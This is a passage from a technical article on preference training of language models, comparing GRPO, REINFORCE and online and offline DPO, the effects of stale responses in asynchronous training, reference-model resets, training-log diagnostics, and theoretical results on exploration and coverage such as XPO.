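If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. This amplifies rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. Without the division, GRPO's advantages match the leave-one-out ones up to a constant factor.

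GRPO also limits how far a batch can move the policy. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the response was generated. If the limit is 20%, raising the probability of a token in a good response no longer improves the objective once the ratio passes 1.2.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Responses used per prompt |
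|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 2 |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out, GRPO | Policy | Reference, if there is a KL penalty | Several |
| PPO | Policy and value network | Reference, if there is a KL penalty | 1 or more |

The judge also needs memory, unless it is a program rather than a model. A model takes far more memory in training than when frozen, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter. In a common set-up, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB frozen and 128 GB in training, not counting the memory for the text. PPO's value network adds a lot of memory because it is trained too.

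DPO is the natural choice when the judge can only compare responses or when memory is limited. GRPO suits tasks where a program or a reliable reward model scores every response, because it uses the whole group of responses and the size of the differences between their scores. The leave-one-out method is a simpler alternative when the responses are fresh and each batch gets a single update. If the scores are poorly calibrated but rank the responses correctly, DPO is probably safer because it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores.

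### Every update, every few updates, or large rounds

Lanchantin and colleagues compared the losses and the schedules. For everyday requests, they trained on 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and used Athene-RM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to pick the best and worst responses. For mathematics, they drew on about 261,000 problems with known answers. A program checked each response, and the team paired a random right answer with a random wrong one, skipping prompts where all the answers were right or all were wrong. GRPO used the same reward model and checking program, and generated new responses at every update.

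The mathematics results are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

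The differences among the last four rows are within the margin of error.

On everyday requests, GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o each judged the finished models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. (The column heads in the published table are out of order. A later table in the paper confirms the order used here.)

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
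|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The large advantage over offline DPO appears under both judges on AlpacaEval, but the ranking of the online methods depends on the judge. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on both tests under GPT-4, while GRPO came first on Arena-Hard under GPT-4o. On that test, refreshing responses every ten updates also scored 7 points below fully online training under GPT-4o, a gap too large to be noise. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use for these requests, at least with the settings used. With only 1,000 prompts and 32 per batch, the model would have gone through all the prompts about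 three times between refreshes.

To make fuller use of the responses, the team tried pairing every right answer with every wrong one, and also combining this with the GRPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference. For GRPO, increasing the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 8 raised the Math500 score from 55.7% to 58.1%, while 12 responses gave 57.6%.

The choice of prompts had a much larger effect. Online DPO on everyday requests alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt gave a Math500 score of 57.3% and an AlpacaEval score of 65.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly above the 62.8% from everyday requests alone. Online training can therefore damage a skill that its prompts leave out, and a developer won't notice without testing that skill.

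This evidence, all from one starting model, supports refreshing the responses every few updates when the judge is a model or a program. With human judges, a few large rounds are still the practical choice.

### How stale the responses may be

In a synchronous loop, the machines that train the model wait while others generate responses, and vice versa. Asynchronous training runs both at once, so the policy always learns from responses written by a slightly older version of itself. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how old the responses can be before training suffers. The policies were small Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. The policy generated enough responses for N updates at a time, with N between 1 and 64.

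PPO did best when every response was fresh. Its win rate dropped only slightly with two updates per refresh (N = 2), but it kept falling as N grew. Staleness mainly slowed PPO down, since it still reached the same win rate at a given KL divergence, but later. Online DPO tolerated staleness much better and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Imitating the better of two responses was much less robust, so DPO's advantage probably comes from contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one. Larger policies also tolerated more staleness, while larger reward models made no difference.

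The team then ran a truly asynchronous loop in which the responses were one update old, and this lag appeared to have almost no effect on performance. With Llama 3.1 8B, synchronous and asynchronous online DPO both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training.

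The number of updates since the last refresh does not alone show how stale the responses are, because a model changes more in ten large updates than in ten small ones. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the refresh interval (8, 16 or 32 updates) and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics without correcting for staleness.

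```
interval × learning rate ≤ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶    stable in every run
interval × learning rate ≥ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶    collapsed in every run of the main sweep
```

A developer who refreshes half as often therefore needs to halve the learning rate. Runs above the limit can improve for a while before the reward suddenly drops, after about 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and about 320 at 10⁻⁷, so lowering the learning rate may only postpone the collapse. These times are rough because the team could date each collapse only to the nearest refresh and ran most settings once. The limit applies to GRPO rather than to DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO loop on everyday requests trained well with a product of 10⁻⁵, three times the level at which these GRPO runs collapsed. The tasks and other settings differ, but the contrast fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding.

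Other work with GRPO finds similar limits. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash training system, reports almost no loss in performance at asynchronous ratios of 2 and 8, where the ratio controls the permitted lag. *GAC* (2026) reports substantial losses when responses are 16 updates old and total collapse at 32. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the cause in *Stable Asynchrony*. When the current and older policies differ a lot, the probability ratios become very large for a few responses, which then dominate the update.

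One remedy is to cap the ratio, for example at 2. Huang and colleagues also reduce the learning rate whenever a few responses dominate, and on a long task with tools they matched the results of synchronous training 2.5 times as fast. The correction in *GAC* nearly closed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 53.7%, against 53.8% with fresh responses. Discarding responses that take too long is a cruder remedy, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that it can favour short ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that responses also keep ageing after they are finished, so the log should record each response's age when the policy trains on it.

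### Resetting the reference model and reusing old pairs

At each refresh the developer can keep the original reference model or replace it with the current policy. The formula for the ideal policy shows what changes. If every round reaches its optimum for the same reward and then resets the reference model, the exponentials multiply:

```
after k rounds:  π_k(y|x)  ∝  π_original(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β )
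```

If the reference model is reset to the current policy after each round, k rounds give the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. The penalty then limits how much the policy changes in each round, but not its total drift from the original model. In the earlier example of a model that gives the better of two answers 10% of the time, training with β = 1 and a fixed reference model raises that share to 23%, however many rounds there are. With resets, the share reaches 45% after two rounds and more than 99.9% after ten.

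Resetting the reference model can still make training more stable. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model's shorter answers were more often right at the start of training. With a fixed reference model, online DPO could make answers shorter and shorter until accuracy fell. Resetting the reference model at every refresh prevented this, and answers then gradually grew longer. For everyday requests, they kept the original reference model and used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1. *Humanline* (2025) describes a loop that loads both the policy and the reference model from the previous round's checkpoint.

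The choice to reset the reference model can reasonably depend on what judges the responses. Resetting lets the policy drift from the original model without limit, which is less dangerous when the judge is a program that checks answers, because it stays accurate as the policy changes. A reward model does not, so keeping the original reference model is the safer default with one. If the developer resets it anyway, the log should still track the KL divergence from the original model, because the divergence from the latest reference model returns to zero every round.

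Old pairs are worth keeping for retraining the judge, as Wolf and colleagues' pooled comparisons showed. They are less useful for training the policy because it no longer generates many of the rejected responses, and after a reset, DPO gives those pairs full weight again. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that two or three updates on the same batch raised the win rate per sample for their smaller models but also increased the KL divergence.

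Some newer methods are designed to reuse old responses. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports matching or beating GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* stores responses from many versions of the policy and performs better when it favours recent and high-scoring ones. With ordinary DPO or GRPO, it is simpler to discard old pairs from the policy's training data.

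### Reading the training log

Training is designed to raise the judge's score, so a rising score can't show whether the policy is really improving. The log should also include the KL divergence, the average response length, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, and the win rate on held-out prompts, as scored by a judge not used in training.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | First thing to change |
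|---|---|---|
| KL rises and the held-out win rate rises | Normal progress | Nothing; save checkpoints |
| KL and the judge's score rise, the held-out win rate falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the best checkpoint, then refresh the judge |
| KL jumps within a few updates | Updates too large | Lower the learning rate |
| Length climbs along with the judge's score | Length bias in the judge | Limit length differences within pairs, or penalise length |
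| Length collapses on checkable tasks | The policy exploits a link between short and correct | Reset the reference model at each refresh; lower the learning rate |
| Preferred and rejected responses both become much less likely | Stale or off-policy pairs | Refresh more often |
| Reward drops suddenly after steady gains | Interval too long for the learning rate | Shorten the interval or cut the learning rate |
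| A general-knowledge score falls by 10 to 20 points | Probably a bug | Check the code before tuning anything |

The last row is Lambert's rule of thumb, based on how rarely preference training changes scores on such tests by much. No experiment here compares these remedies, so the right-hand column is only a sensible order in which to try them. Raising beta is a weaker remedy for over-optimisation than it seems, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty it controls had much the same effect as stopping training early.

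The KL divergence can mislead because it is summed over tokens, so a policy whose answers double in length shows a higher figure even if it has changed no more per token. Responses that reach the length limit can also mislead, because a reward model scores truncated text unpredictably. Lambert advises scoring only finished responses and giving the others a fixed penalty.

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge without warning. In their mathematics runs, they made divergence less common by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so with a tiny epsilon, even near-zero, mostly random gradients cause full-sized steps. To limit length bias, they chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward and left the training unchanged. They also measured a sharp loss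 of diversity in the mathematics runs.

Small changes in the win rate are not a reason to intervene, because they may be noise. Lambert reports that repeated evaluations of the same models had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on MMLU, a knowledge test. A collapse can also come with little warning. Song, Xu and colleagues tracked how closely successive gradients aligned, and near the stability limit this measure looked normal until just before the collapse.

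### What large training runs do in 2026

Large developers now use reinforcement learning mostly on tasks with checkable results, such as coding and tool use, and preference training is one stage among several. For Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model whose developers published their compute use, a full set of DPO trial runs took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days, and the team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

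The largest runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks, across about a million training environments, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). Reflection pre-trained Beam, released in October 2026, for less than four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500, with over 100 million sampled attempts. For DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training.

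At this scale, generating responses takes much of the time, and one very long response can leave thousands of GPUs idle. Developers therefore train asynchronously, using responses from a slightly older version of the model. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model also compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. Capping the probability ratio also corrects for this difference, and the main open-source training libraries have adopted it. Many reasoning runs drop the KL penalty, which saves the memory a reference model would need. Dropping it is easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them.

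For several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, developers add a further step. They train a separate specialist model for each domain, then train a single final model on its own fresh responses, with the specialists as teachers. This training is still on-policy, but the feedback comes from the specialists' probabilities instead of preference pairs.

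## Why ordinary sampling can miss the best responses

A training loop can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. If sampling never produces the best response, the judge never evaluates it, so a better judge or a more frequent refresh makes no difference.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt: a usual one, an improved one and an excellent one. The table shows each response's probability under the reference model, its true reward, and its probability under the ideal policy.

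| Response | Reference model | Reward | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.5 | Ideal, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 0 | 75.7% | 44.2% | 0.03% |
| Improved | 9.9% | 1 | 22.6% | 35.9% | 0.4% |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 3 | 1.7% | 19.8% | 99.5% |

A policy that never gives the excellent response but is otherwise ideal loses at most 0.02 points of penalised reward (the reward minus the KL penalty) at β = 1. It loses 0.11 points at β = 0.5 and 1.07 at β = 0.2, where the ideal policy gives the excellent response almost every time. Yet a set of 1,000 samples from the reference model has a 37% chance of not including that response.

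Early training can make the excellent response even harder to find. Suppose the first batch contains only the usual and improved responses, and the policy learns exactly how much better the improved one is but treats the excellent one as no better than the usual one. With β = 0.2, the improved response's probability rises to 94%, and the excellent one's falls from 0.1% to 0.006%. Another 1,000 samples from the updated policy have only a 6% chance of including the excellent response. With β = 1, its probability falls only to 0.085%.

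### How long online DPO can stay stuck

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this kind of failure can last a very long time. Their Proposition 2.1 covers any β below (ln 2)/8, about 0.087, with rewards between 0 and 1. For each such β, they construct a reference model with which online DPO has about a 37% chance of staying at least 1/8 of a point below the best possible penalised reward for this many rounds:

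```
½ · exp( 1 / (8β) )
```

That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, where a round is one pair of responses to one prompt.

The proof uses two responses. The worse one has a reward of 1/2, and the reference model gives it almost every time. The better one has a reward of 1 and a probability of exp(−1/(8β)), or about 1 in 518 at β = 0.02. The ideal policy would almost always give the better one. But while the policy still equals the reference model, both responses in a pair are usually the worse one. The two terms in the DPO formula then cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy. Training can therefore leave the policy unchanged, and the next pair comes from the same distribution.

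The wait is therefore the time it takes for a rare response to appear. Lowering β lets the ideal policy favour responses that are rarer under the reference model, though it doesn't change how rare any particular response is. The rarest responses worth finding become exponentially rarer as β falls. A developer who lowers β to get more improvement from training may therefore be aiming for responses that sampling is very unlikely to produce.

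The construction is artificial in two ways. Training can produce only the reference model or the ideal policy, and ties go to the reference model. A real network can end up anywhere in between, and updates on other prompts will also change it. The usual β of 0.1 is outside the stated range, but that range scales with the rewards, because only the ratio of reward to β affects the ideal policy. If the two rewards are 2.5 and 5, a β of 0.1 gives the same 259 rounds as a β of 0.02 with rewards of 1/2 and 1. A judge would then prefer the better response 92% of the time, which is not an extreme preference.

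A sampler that tossed a coin between the two responses would produce the better one almost immediately, so the failure also isn't caused by the number of possible responses. Every pair in the example is on-policy, which rules out the staleness that hurts offline training. Xie and colleagues note that PPO can fail for the same reason. They add that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β even when the reference model's coverage is good. The version of XPO, their exploration method, that they analyse therefore draws one response in each pair from the reference model. In the three-response example, this would keep the chance of drawing the excellent response at 0.1% per reference sample after the first update.

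### Fewer judgments, but not fewer samples

Deliberate exploration can shorten the wait for online DPO, but it can't remove the whole cost. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that online DPO combines: the number of responses a method samples and the number it has judged. In their framework, a method can find out about a response only by sampling it from a model. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the ideal policy's probability for a response and the reference model's:

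```
C = largest value of  π_ideal(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)
```

In the three-response example, C is 17 at β = 1, 198 at β = 0.5 and 995 at β = 0.2. It can never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are

```
online DPO, judgments:              at least  min( C, exp(R/β) )
deliberate exploration, judgments:  about     d² / ε²
any method, samples:                at least  min( C, exp(R/(2β)) )
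```

Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the ideal policy. In this simplified model of a language model, each response has d numerical features, and the policy multiplies the reference model's probability by an exponential of a weighted sum of those features. The last line applies when R = 1 and d is at least 1/β³, which is 1,000 at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 0.01. The only way to avoid this result is to have at least an eighth of all possible responses judged, which is infeasible for text.

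In the proof, one excellent response is hidden among many others. The reference model rarely gives it, and a modified policy gives it often only if the policy's weights already point almost exactly towards it. Whatever the training objective, a method must find the response either by trying an enormous number of different weights or by drawing about C samples from the reference model.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few judgments while drawing as many samples as the limit requires. It draws many pairs from the reference model but sends a pair to the judge only if the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences in pairs already judged. In the three-response example, it might draw several thousand responses and skip judging most pairs in which both are the usual one. It then fits a reward to the judged pairs and samples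 from a policy that doesn't use the reward where the features are still uncertain. The number of judgments doesn't depend on C.

This matters most with human judges. A developer may be able to generate 3,000 responses to a prompt, but can't pay people to read them all. The drawback is that the finished policy, unlike an ordinary language model, has to sample repeatedly from the reference model to produce one response, accepting or rejecting each candidate. This can take about C samples, or roughly a thousand when C is 995. Foster and colleagues prove that exploring only by changing the training objective, as XPO does, can't provide the same guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

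Exploring token by token can reduce the amount of sampling needed much further. If the ideal policy makes each of a response's 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely, while the ratio for each token is only 1.1. Foster and colleagues prove that if a method can restart from partial responses, the amount of sampling it needs depends on the token-level ratio rather than the ratio for the whole response. The proof also assumes that an ordinary token-by-token model can represent the ideal policy in their simplified setting.

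### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Several newer theorems suggest that ordinary sampling can be efficient. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop with no exploration term. In each round, the first response comes from the current policy and the second from the reference model. The algorithm then fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and adopts the ideal policy for that estimate. "Greedy" means that it adds no bonus for uncertainty to the estimate. The policy still samples responses at random.

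Regret measures performance as the total shortfall from the ideal policy's penalised reward over T rounds. In ordinary bandit problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and there is no KL penalty. Even with careful exploration, worst-case regret in these problems grows in proportion to √T. A greedy learner can do far worse, because it may abandon the best option after a few unlucky results and never try it again.

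The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy the algorithm could adopt gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. No response the reference model can produce ever disappears, so the data keep providing some information about all of them. Wu and colleagues use this to prove that

```
regret after T rounds  ≤  constant · exp(1/β) · D · log(N·T/δ)
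```

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. D is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new response can surprise a learner whose estimate already fits everything it has seen. For a fixed β, this is a strong result. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T, so the average shortfall per round soon becomes tiny. The method also avoids computing exploration bonuses, which is often impractical for large models, and a similar bound holds when no single score explains the judge's preferences.

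Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension, which can be huge for flexible reward models. When the judge gives scores, their bound for greedy sampling is

```
regret after T rounds  ≤  constant · (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ)
```

and they prove similar results for comparisons.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves an even stronger result for an easier goal. Its measure checks only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, and ignores how often the policy gives that response. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy online RLHF, and of the equivalent form of online DPO, stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. With a fixed dataset sampled from the reference model, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proofs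 assume that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions, and that each candidate scores its top response above the runner-up by some minimum margin.

Kang's distinction helps explain why preference training often seems to work faster than the older bounds suggest. Training can identify the best response long before the policy converges to the right probabilities. But this is useful only if there is a way to produce that response. A program can look up the best of three responses, but a developer using a language model usually has to sample candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, so a response with a probability of 0.1% is still hard to obtain.

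The simulations in both papers leave out the difficult case, where the reference model rarely produces the best response. Wu and colleagues used six responses and β = 1, and greedy sampling did slightly worse than methods with an exploration bonus. Kang also used six responses, with β between 1/3 and 1, and the learned policy picked the best one in nearly all contexts well before round 100. His reference model gave all six the same probability, so twenty samples had only a 3% chance of missing any particular response, and finding the best one took no deliberate exploration.

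### How each round improves coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why ordinary on-policy DPO can beat offline DPO without any exploration term. The argument is that a sufficiently large first batch contains at least some information about the ideal policy, so the first update moves the policy closer to it. The updated policy gives more probability to the responses that matter, so the second batch is more informative than the first, and the cycle repeats.

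The three-response example shows how powerful this can be. Suppose the first batch includes the excellent response, and the policy learns only half of each true reward: 0, 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 0.2, the probability of sampling the excellent response rises from 0.1% in the first round to 46% in the second.

The theorem uses the same simplified model of a policy as Foster and colleagues. The error ε is now the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones, and W is the largest size those weights can have, which the proof takes to be about 1/β. If C_f is a measure of coverage based on features, the numbers of comparisons needed, leaving out constants and most logarithms, are

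```
offline:    C_f / ε²
on-policy:  the larger of  C_f · ln(W/ε)  and  W² / ε²
```

In offline training, the data needed because of poor coverage is therefore multiplied by 1/ε², so it grows quickly as the required precision increases. In on-policy training, it is multiplied only by about ln(W/ε). A 1/ε² term remains because the judge's choices are random and precise estimates need many of them, but poor coverage no longer multiplies that term. The table uses C_f = 10,000 and W = 10, and only its orders of magnitude are meaningful.

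| Error | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

This result requires every batch to exceed a threshold of about C_f, so in this example the policy needs more than 10,000 comparisons before its first update. The proof doesn't cover smaller batches. In the worst case, C_f grows exponentially with W. Its simplest upper bound is exp(2W), about 485 million when β = 0.1.

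The batches between the first and last can often be smaller. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the ideal one, gradually shrinking these middle batches gives the same precision with fewer comparisons in total. The first batch still needs to be large to overcome poor coverage, as does the last to provide the precision. Developers usually generate the same number of responses in every round, and this result is a reason to generate more of them in the first.

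### Whether the results conflict

Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling is efficient when β is fixed and the number of rounds grows. Xie and colleagues prove that it can become extremely slow as β shrinks. These results do not conflict, because only the first holds β fixed. The table compares them for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| β | Rounds online DPO can stay stuck | Factor in Wu and colleagues' bound | Factor in Wang and colleagues' bound |
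|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not covered | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | Not covered | 22,000 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.05 | 6 | 485 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁸⁸ |

A policy that never left the reference model would lose at most 1 point per round. A regret bound is therefore of no use to a developer until the number of rounds exceeds the bound's leading factor. That happens quickly at β = 1, but at β = 0.02 Wu and colleagues' bound would need more than 10²¹ rounds to become useful, so 259 rounds without progress would be consistent with it.

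Kang's limit on total regret can be extremely large because it grows exponentially as β shrinks. If rewards lie between −B and B, a policy can give a response up to exp(2B/β) times the probability that the reference model gives it. With B = 1, this ratio can reach 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. For pairs of responses, the limit on regret grows at least with the fourth power of this ratio, which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

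Kang's offline bound doesn't contain this ratio, but one of its constants still depends on how rare a response is. That constant measures how much worse a wrong reward function fits comparisons drawn from the reference model. If two reward functions disagree only about a response with a probability of 0.1%, about 99.8% of pairs don't include that response and so can't be used to distinguish the two functions. The constant is then at most a few thousandths, and the number of comparisons the bound requires grows with the inverse square of the constant.

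These factors are upper limits from proofs, and real training loops may do much better. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs a factor of exp(1/β). Xie and colleagues' example suggests that it needs some exponential factor. Their argument carries over to Wu and colleagues' algorithm if ties go to the reference model, because the algorithm then draws both responses from that model until the better response in the example appears. The loss over those rounds is at least exp(1/(8β))/16 points, so the true exponent could be anywhere in the very wide range from 1/(8β) to 1/β.

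The exponential comes from greedy sampling, and a learner that explores deliberately can avoid it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyses an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty when choosing among K separate options. Its regret is within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible, which grows like (K/β) · log(β²T/K) once the number of rounds, T, is large. For Xie and colleagues' two responses at β = 0.01, this is a few hundred points over 134,000 rounds, compared with at least 16,800 for online DPO while it is stuck. The comparison is rough because the algorithm receives scores and online DPO receives only preferences. The result also doesn't transfer directly to language models, where K would be the number of possible texts.

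Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when β, the strength of the penalty, is large, and that methods with an exploration bonus have the better one when β is small. The bound for an exploring method is roughly the greedy bound with exp(2/β) replaced by the eluder dimension. At β = 0.1, greedy sampling would have the better guarantee only if the eluder dimension exceeded several hundred million. Nobody knows how large the eluder dimension effectively is for a modern reward model, so comparing the bounds doesn't show which method works better in practice.

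The result on improving coverage is easier to reconcile with the others. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes the results of Xie and Foster and their colleagues as limits on the number of samples needed before learning can begin, and its own result as the speed of convergence after that. It calls the initial threshold inevitable when sampling from the reference model. Offline methods face the same barrier. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that the dataset they need grows in proportion to the ideal policy's coverage ratio, C.

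The loop therefore still needs many samples to find the excellent response, but once that response has appeared and the judge has preferred it, a few rounds can make it common. Until then, further rounds on the same prompt may not help at all. In the example with β = 0.2, the first update made the response about sixteen times rarer. If a loop improves quickly and then stops, the policy may have refined all the responses that sampling found without producing a better one.

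### When similar responses help

The three-response example assumes that comparing two responses gives the policy no information about the third. In a real network, responses share words, style and reasoning steps, so an update on one changes the probabilities of others. Suppose the improved response includes a check of one step in its working, the excellent one includes checks of three, and the reward is one point per check. The policy can then learn this rule from comparisons between the usual and improved responses alone. With β = 0.2, a policy that applied the rule would give the excellent response 99.5% of the time, even though that response never appeared in training.

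Even partial generalisation makes a large difference. The table shows how the first update changes the probability of the excellent response at β = 0.2, depending on the reward generalised to it from comparisons of the other two responses.

| Inferred reward | Probability after the update | Samples needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0005% | 190,000 |
| 0 | 0.006% | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 10 |
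| 3 (correct) | 99.5% | 1 |

Without the update, finding the excellent response would take 1,000 samples on average. If the policy learns half of the true reward, ten are enough. But if the excellent response resembles bad ones, generalisation makes the policy even less likely to sample it. For example, an unusual but correct proof might share its opening with many failed attempts.

The theorems allow for generalisation to different degrees. Feature-based coverage depends on how widely the responses vary in their features, so it can be small even when a particular response is extremely rare, provided that more common responses have similar features. Foster and colleagues' lower bound also allows responses to share features, but it still holds in the worst case because, with enough features, the hidden response can differ from everything the policy has learned about. Generalisation can therefore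 make discovery much easier on many tasks, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on a particular one.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also proposes using similarity deliberately. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses, chosen in advance to spread across the features as evenly as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on coverage. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' limit on samples because the method assumes that the developer can select any response directly. For text, that would mean searching through all possible responses to every prompt.

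A model can also reach the best responses by improving gradually instead of finding one in a single lucky sample, as in Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments. The difficult tasks are those where partial progress earns no reward, such as a proof that gets credit only if every step is right.

Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated sampling from pre-trained models found good responses on the tasks tested, so coverage may often be adequate. A developer can check this before training by drawing a few thousand responses from the reference model to each of a few representative prompts and having the judge score them. If excellent responses appear, training can reinforce them. If none appears in 3,000 samples for a prompt, a training loop that draws far fewer is unlikely to find one unless training on other prompts makes them more common.

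## Rewarding the model for trying unlikely responses

When ordinary sampling almost never produces an excellent response, a developer can change the training loss so that the policy tries less likely responses. Most methods of this kind follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the learner assumes an untested option is as good as the evidence allows until someone judges it. A person choosing restaurants this way would try each new place once, unless bad reviews had already ruled it out. The learner either finds a good option or uses the judgment to correct its overestimate.

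In simple problems, a learner applies this principle by calculating an upper limit on each option's reward. Nobody can do this reliably for a large neural network. In May 2024, three teams independently published nearly the same workaround, which adds a bonus to the training loss. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, the bonus favours the one under which the best achievable policy would score highest.

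### XPO step by step

The simplest of the three to follow is XPO, from Xie and colleagues:

```
start with the policy equal to the reference model
repeat:
    draw a prompt x
    sample y from the current policy and y' from the reference model
    the judge picks the better response; add the pair to the dataset
    choose the next policy to minimise
        DPO loss on all pairs so far
        + α · (sum of log π(y'|x) over all reference samples y' so far)
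at the end, keep the policy that scores best on validation data
```

The number α sets the strength of the bonus. With α = 0, XPO is online DPO except that one response in each pair comes from the reference model.

The added term falls when the policy gives less probability to the responses that the reference model usually writes. Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must become more likely. The DPO loss limits which ones, because it resists any change in the relative probabilities of responses the judge has compared but doesn't depend on responses that nobody has judged.

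The earlier three-response example shows the effect at β = 0.2. In that example, the reference model gives the excellent response 0.1% of the time. Suppose the judge has compared only the usual and improved responses, and the policy has learned that the improved one is one point better. Every row below then has the same DPO loss.

| Reward assumed for the excellent response | Its probability | Average of log π over reference samples |
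|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | −2.6 |
| 1.5 | 10% | −2.7 |
| 3 (correct) | 99.5% | −7.9 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | −17.9 |

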